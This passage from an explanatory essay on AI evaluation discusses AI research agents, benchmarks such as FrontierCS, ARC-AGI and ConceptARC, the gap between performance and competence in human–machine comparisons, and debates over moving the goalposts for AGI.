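Two papers are a very small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and leading conferences reject most submissions. Giving other researchers the same six days and budget would show how much of the failure was specific to AI.

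Some evidence points the other way. One of three papers written by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, and a main conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, whose developers helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues reply that peer review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Both problems are good reasons not to rely on one acceptance, but unreliable reviewing is also a reason to be cautious about two rejections.

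FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley, shows that verifiable tasks can include a substantial part of research. Its builders removed the code for the main contribution from 48 published computer science papers and asked agents to write better code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of them. The agents had five hours and no internet access. However, the original researchers had already found the problem and shown that it was worth solving. Those two steps are much of what the agents in the open-ended experiment did badly.

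The mathematical results are a stronger challenge to any simple division between tasks. A proof can be checked once it exists, but a mathematician can't know in advance which of countless approaches will lead to one. Finding it can require new concepts and the judgement to abandon a failing idea, the same skills that Kapoor and colleagues consider missing from AI research agents. Perhaps a model can develop that judgement more easily where it can check its progress along the way. If so, the two kinds of task would still differ, but in how often the system gets reliable feedback rather than in how creative the work is.

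The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. METR found that models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The open-ended research experiment measured performance at only one time, so it can't show a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with newer models, which would show whether the agents are catching up.

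## Whether a machine must solve a task as people do

Anyone who only needs a proof, a forecast or a working program can usually ignore how an AI system produced it. Researchers disagree about whether the method matters when judging if a system can reason abstractly. Some think abstract reasoning includes using the concepts people use, while others think any reliable method counts.

### Two views of the intended ability

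Beger and colleagues take the first view of ARC-style puzzles. They point out that Chollet introduced ARC as a measure of "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". A model that gets a grid right by sorting colour codes has not shown that kind of ability. They also expect systems that grasp human concepts to generalise better and to explain themselves in ways people can follow. They accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be an advantage elsewhere, such as in finding patterns in protein sequences.

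As further evidence of a difference, the researchers counted words in the rules that people and models gave with correct answers. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" or "line", while models more often used words for the grid, such as "cell" or "row". The researchers chose the words by hand and call the analysis preliminary. The people had seen pictures and the models had received numbers, which probably affected how each described the puzzles.

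Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, take the second view. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, whatever its method. They use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging models by human standards without justifying those standards, and refusing to accept that a real ability could differ from ours. One form, mechanistic chauvinism, is assuming that a model's solution isn't general whenever it differs substantially from the human strategy.

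Their example is addition. Many people add 478 and 256 from right to left, carrying as they go. Others might add the hundreds, tens and units separately, to get 600 + 120 + 14 = 734. Both methods work for numbers of any length, so a machine that used an even stranger general method could still be competent. Memorising the answers would not make it competent, because a table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million correct entries but none for 1,000 + 1.

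Both sides separate performance from competence. Beger and colleagues cite Millière and Rathkopf in support of the distinction, and neither side would say that the table can add. The two sides disagree about rules that differ from the human one but work on new cases. Beger and colleagues would still count such a rule as a failure to show humanlike abstraction.

### When an unfamiliar rule breaks

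In the puzzle where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule about sizes and colour codes fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong test grid. Suppose each grid has five objects whose sizes are unrelated to their positions. The two smallest will be the top and bottom ones in one grid out of ten, so a rule that removes the two smallest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting three demonstrations. A solver that tries 2,000 equally arbitrary rules will find about two that fit, on average, and each of those has a one in ten chance of working on the next grid.

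Other unintended rules fit for better reasons. The table shows two that Beger and colleagues list, with a case that breaks each:

| Rule | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the grid's edge | Thin magenta objects outside a closed shape | A solid 3×3 object outside the shape, whose centre cell stays magenta |
| o3: delete the background cells, then find the smallest block that repeats | Solid patterns that repeat exactly | Patterns with holes, which the rule closes up |

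Gemini's rule, which comes from a puzzle about inside and outside, needs only a small repair. It should remove the whole object if any of its cells touches the outer area. The repaired rule checks whether a path leads from the object to the edge of the grid, and it works for closed shapes of any size or colour. It would be hard to deny that a system using this rule can tell inside from outside, even if most people would solve the puzzle just by looking.

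The repaired rule still gives different answers from people in some cases. If the surrounding shape has a small gap, a path leads out through it, so the rule removes an object that many people would call inside. The demonstrations may not show which answer is right. A few grids always fit many rules, and the answer key follows the one that the puzzle's author found natural. ARC therefore measures agreement with human ideas of a natural rule as well as the ability to find rules. This partly supports the first view, because a machine has to extend the examples as people would, though it doesn't have to go through the same steps.

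To check that, testers need new cases in which the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. A puzzle's own test grids may not include any. Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack would have worked on all three test grids in its puzzle. In another puzzle, only two answers were plausible, so a rule that missed the concept could still be right about half the time, and would get three such grids all right about one time in eight.

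On the second view, a system has an ability if its method works across the relevant range of cases. This view is also incomplete, because someone has to choose the range. The table of sums is perfect for a shop where no bill reaches 1,000. The range should follow from the claim, so for a claim about addition in general it has to include larger numbers, and for a claim about human concepts it has to include the cases people would recognise as examples of those concepts.

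### Failures that hide an ability

Both views allow for a system that has an ability but fails the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows an example from research on infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, apparently because they expected unsupported things to fall.

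Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master it made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the human capacity for language.

Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair" and proposes three ways to make them. Researchers can place human limits on machines, place machine limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach, using patterns of visual noise that image-recognition networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a "crossword puzzle". The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the researchers asked people to choose from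 labels on that list too. People picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a later re-analysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, disputed how strong this agreement was, although its reviewers noted that the agreement remained above chance. The machine's answers seemed strange at least partly because of the list of labels.

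People and machines can still perform differently under fair conditions. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that could learn to tell whether one shape enclosed another but not whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Not all machines have that limit. By 2025, o3 solved 83% of ConceptARC's "same versus different" tasks when it received them as numbers and could use Python, compared with 68% for people. It solved only 27% when it received them as images.

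Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, study how the form of a question can add auxiliary demands, which are challenges unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a demand for reading, while using larger numbers makes the test harder but still tests the same ability. A test with fewer auxiliary demands isn't necessarily easier, but its scores depend less on unrelated abilities.

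A tester can check a model's grasp of grammar, for example, by showing it "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and asking which is more correct. The model then has to understand the question and answer with a number. The tester can avoid these extra demands by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank compared both methods on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better when measured by probabilities, and the difference tended to be smaller for larger models.

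They found a similar pattern in three of the four abilities they studied, but not in the one tested with trick questions that had tempting wrong answers. When they followed one model through its training, the purer tests of word prediction and analogy also revealed ability earlier. A skill that seems to appear suddenly in larger models may therefore already have been present in smaller ones that couldn't cope with the question.

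Today's leading models are much larger, and few would fail a question about grammar. But strong models can still fail because of test conditions, as GPT-6 Astra did when the standard harness discarded its reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. Besides task demands, they say, a model can fail because of limits on how much computation it can do before it answers. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

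One part of a network can also interfere with another. In an experiment on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, a network had already formed a general method, but memorised answers still hurt its performance on new sums. Its performance improved once training had removed those answers. Such a network can't be classified simply as calculating or remembering, because for a while it does both.

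### Who decides what counts as an obstacle

Unequal preparation can make people and machines perform differently. In an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "are" must match "keys", though the experiment used more deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen later put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more complex than those the people had faced.

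Other cases are harder to judge. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. In one, for example, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without software to help.

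Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible, because people also have to keep track of positions but can look back at the alphabet. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can count with code should recover most of the lost accuracy. If it still fails, the excuse no longer holds, as happened with Nim. Without a check like this, a model's defenders could blame every failure on the test.

On ConceptARC, o3 with text and Python beat people on counting tasks, 80% to 61%, but did much worse than people on tasks about cleaning up a messy picture, 47% to 89%. The answer to a counting task is often just a short row or column, while a clean-up task requires copying almost the whole grid. Beger and colleagues suspect that models struggle to produce large grids, which would be an auxiliary demand. But about 52% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations in the clean-up tasks were unintended,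 so the models seem to have had trouble with the concept too.

Whether a task demand is auxiliary depends on what the score is claimed to show. Having to read an image accurately is an obstacle in a test of abstraction, but it is part of the job for a robot that sorts parcels.

Comparisons between people and machines should be fair to both. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the bias of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". In the ConceptARC data, at least one person stated the intended rule for 99% of tasks, while o3 did so for 57% in a single run. This compares a group of people, who gave about five rules per task, with a single model that gave one. When the researchers pooled six text-based answers per task from the three models, at least one answer contained the intended rule for 95% of tasks.

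### Giving people the numbers

Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts as models if they received ARC-style puzzles as rows of digits. Firestone's second method suggests an experiment in which researchers randomly give people either the coloured grids or the digits, ask for a rule as well as an answer, and have judges classify the rules without knowing which version each person saw. The researchers could also let only some people colour in the digits, much as some models may use Python to turn an image into numbers.

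If people given the digits often sorted colour codes or picked the largest number, the models' shortcuts would look less like a sign of a different kind of mind and more like the result of a format that makes numbers easier to notice than shapes. If people still worked out where the objects were and described them, the format would be a less likely explanation for the difference between people and models.

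Beger and colleagues' main argument would hold with either result. They argue against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score on the digits. If people took shortcuts too, the digits would be a worse test of abstraction for everyone, and a high score would still be weak evidence of it.

### Moving the goalposts

Some people complain that critics move the goalposts by accepting a test as a measure of intelligence until a machine passes it, then saying that it measured something else. The complaint is fair when critics change the standard only because a machine has met it, but not when they stated the test's limit beforehand or found a fault that would undermine anyone's score, like the one in RAVEN's answer options.

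ARC Prize's record on its first test is mixed. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called ARC the most important unsolved AI benchmark because it aimed to measure generalisation on novel tasks, "the essence of intelligence". Later that month, OpenAI's o3 preview passed the nominal human baseline. Chollet then wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described the same kind of generalisation as "a core aspect of intelligence". A reader of only the first description could reasonably feel that the standard had slipped.

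However, Chollet had warned in 2019 that some of the puzzles might allow shortcuts. The post about o3 played down the score and predicted that the model might get less than 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released got 3% on that test at its medium setting. When the test came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) credited the preview version with real progress but wrote that "there is more work to do to reach AGI".

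The limits of ARC-AGI-3 were public well before September 2026. The paper *ARC-AGI-3*, whose current version dates from April, describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that will require new tests as AI improves. It defines beating the current test as matching or exceeding human action efficiency, on average, in private games new to the system. When GPT-6 Astra did so on the semi-private games, ARC Prize acknowledged that the model had surpassed people by that measure.

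ARC Prize says it also made clear at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the test, said in an interview before GPT-6 Astra's result that saturation wouldn't mean AGI had arrived (Push to Talk, *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*), so ARC Prize didn't invent this limit in response to the result. But it had encouraged high expectations, for example by calling ARC-AGI on its website "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence".

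Donkers added that as long as the test remained unsolved, people could be "very confident that we don't have AGI". An unsolved test is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a low score can come from the conditions of the test, as it partly did with the earliest harness, and because people normally score well below 100%.

In the post about o3, Chollet also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is fixed in advance, so it answers the worry that critics will never be satisfied. But a machine could learn most things as quickly as people do and still fail tasks that happen to suit human eyes or habits. Anyone can also create tasks that are easy for a computer and hard for people, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers in a second, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.
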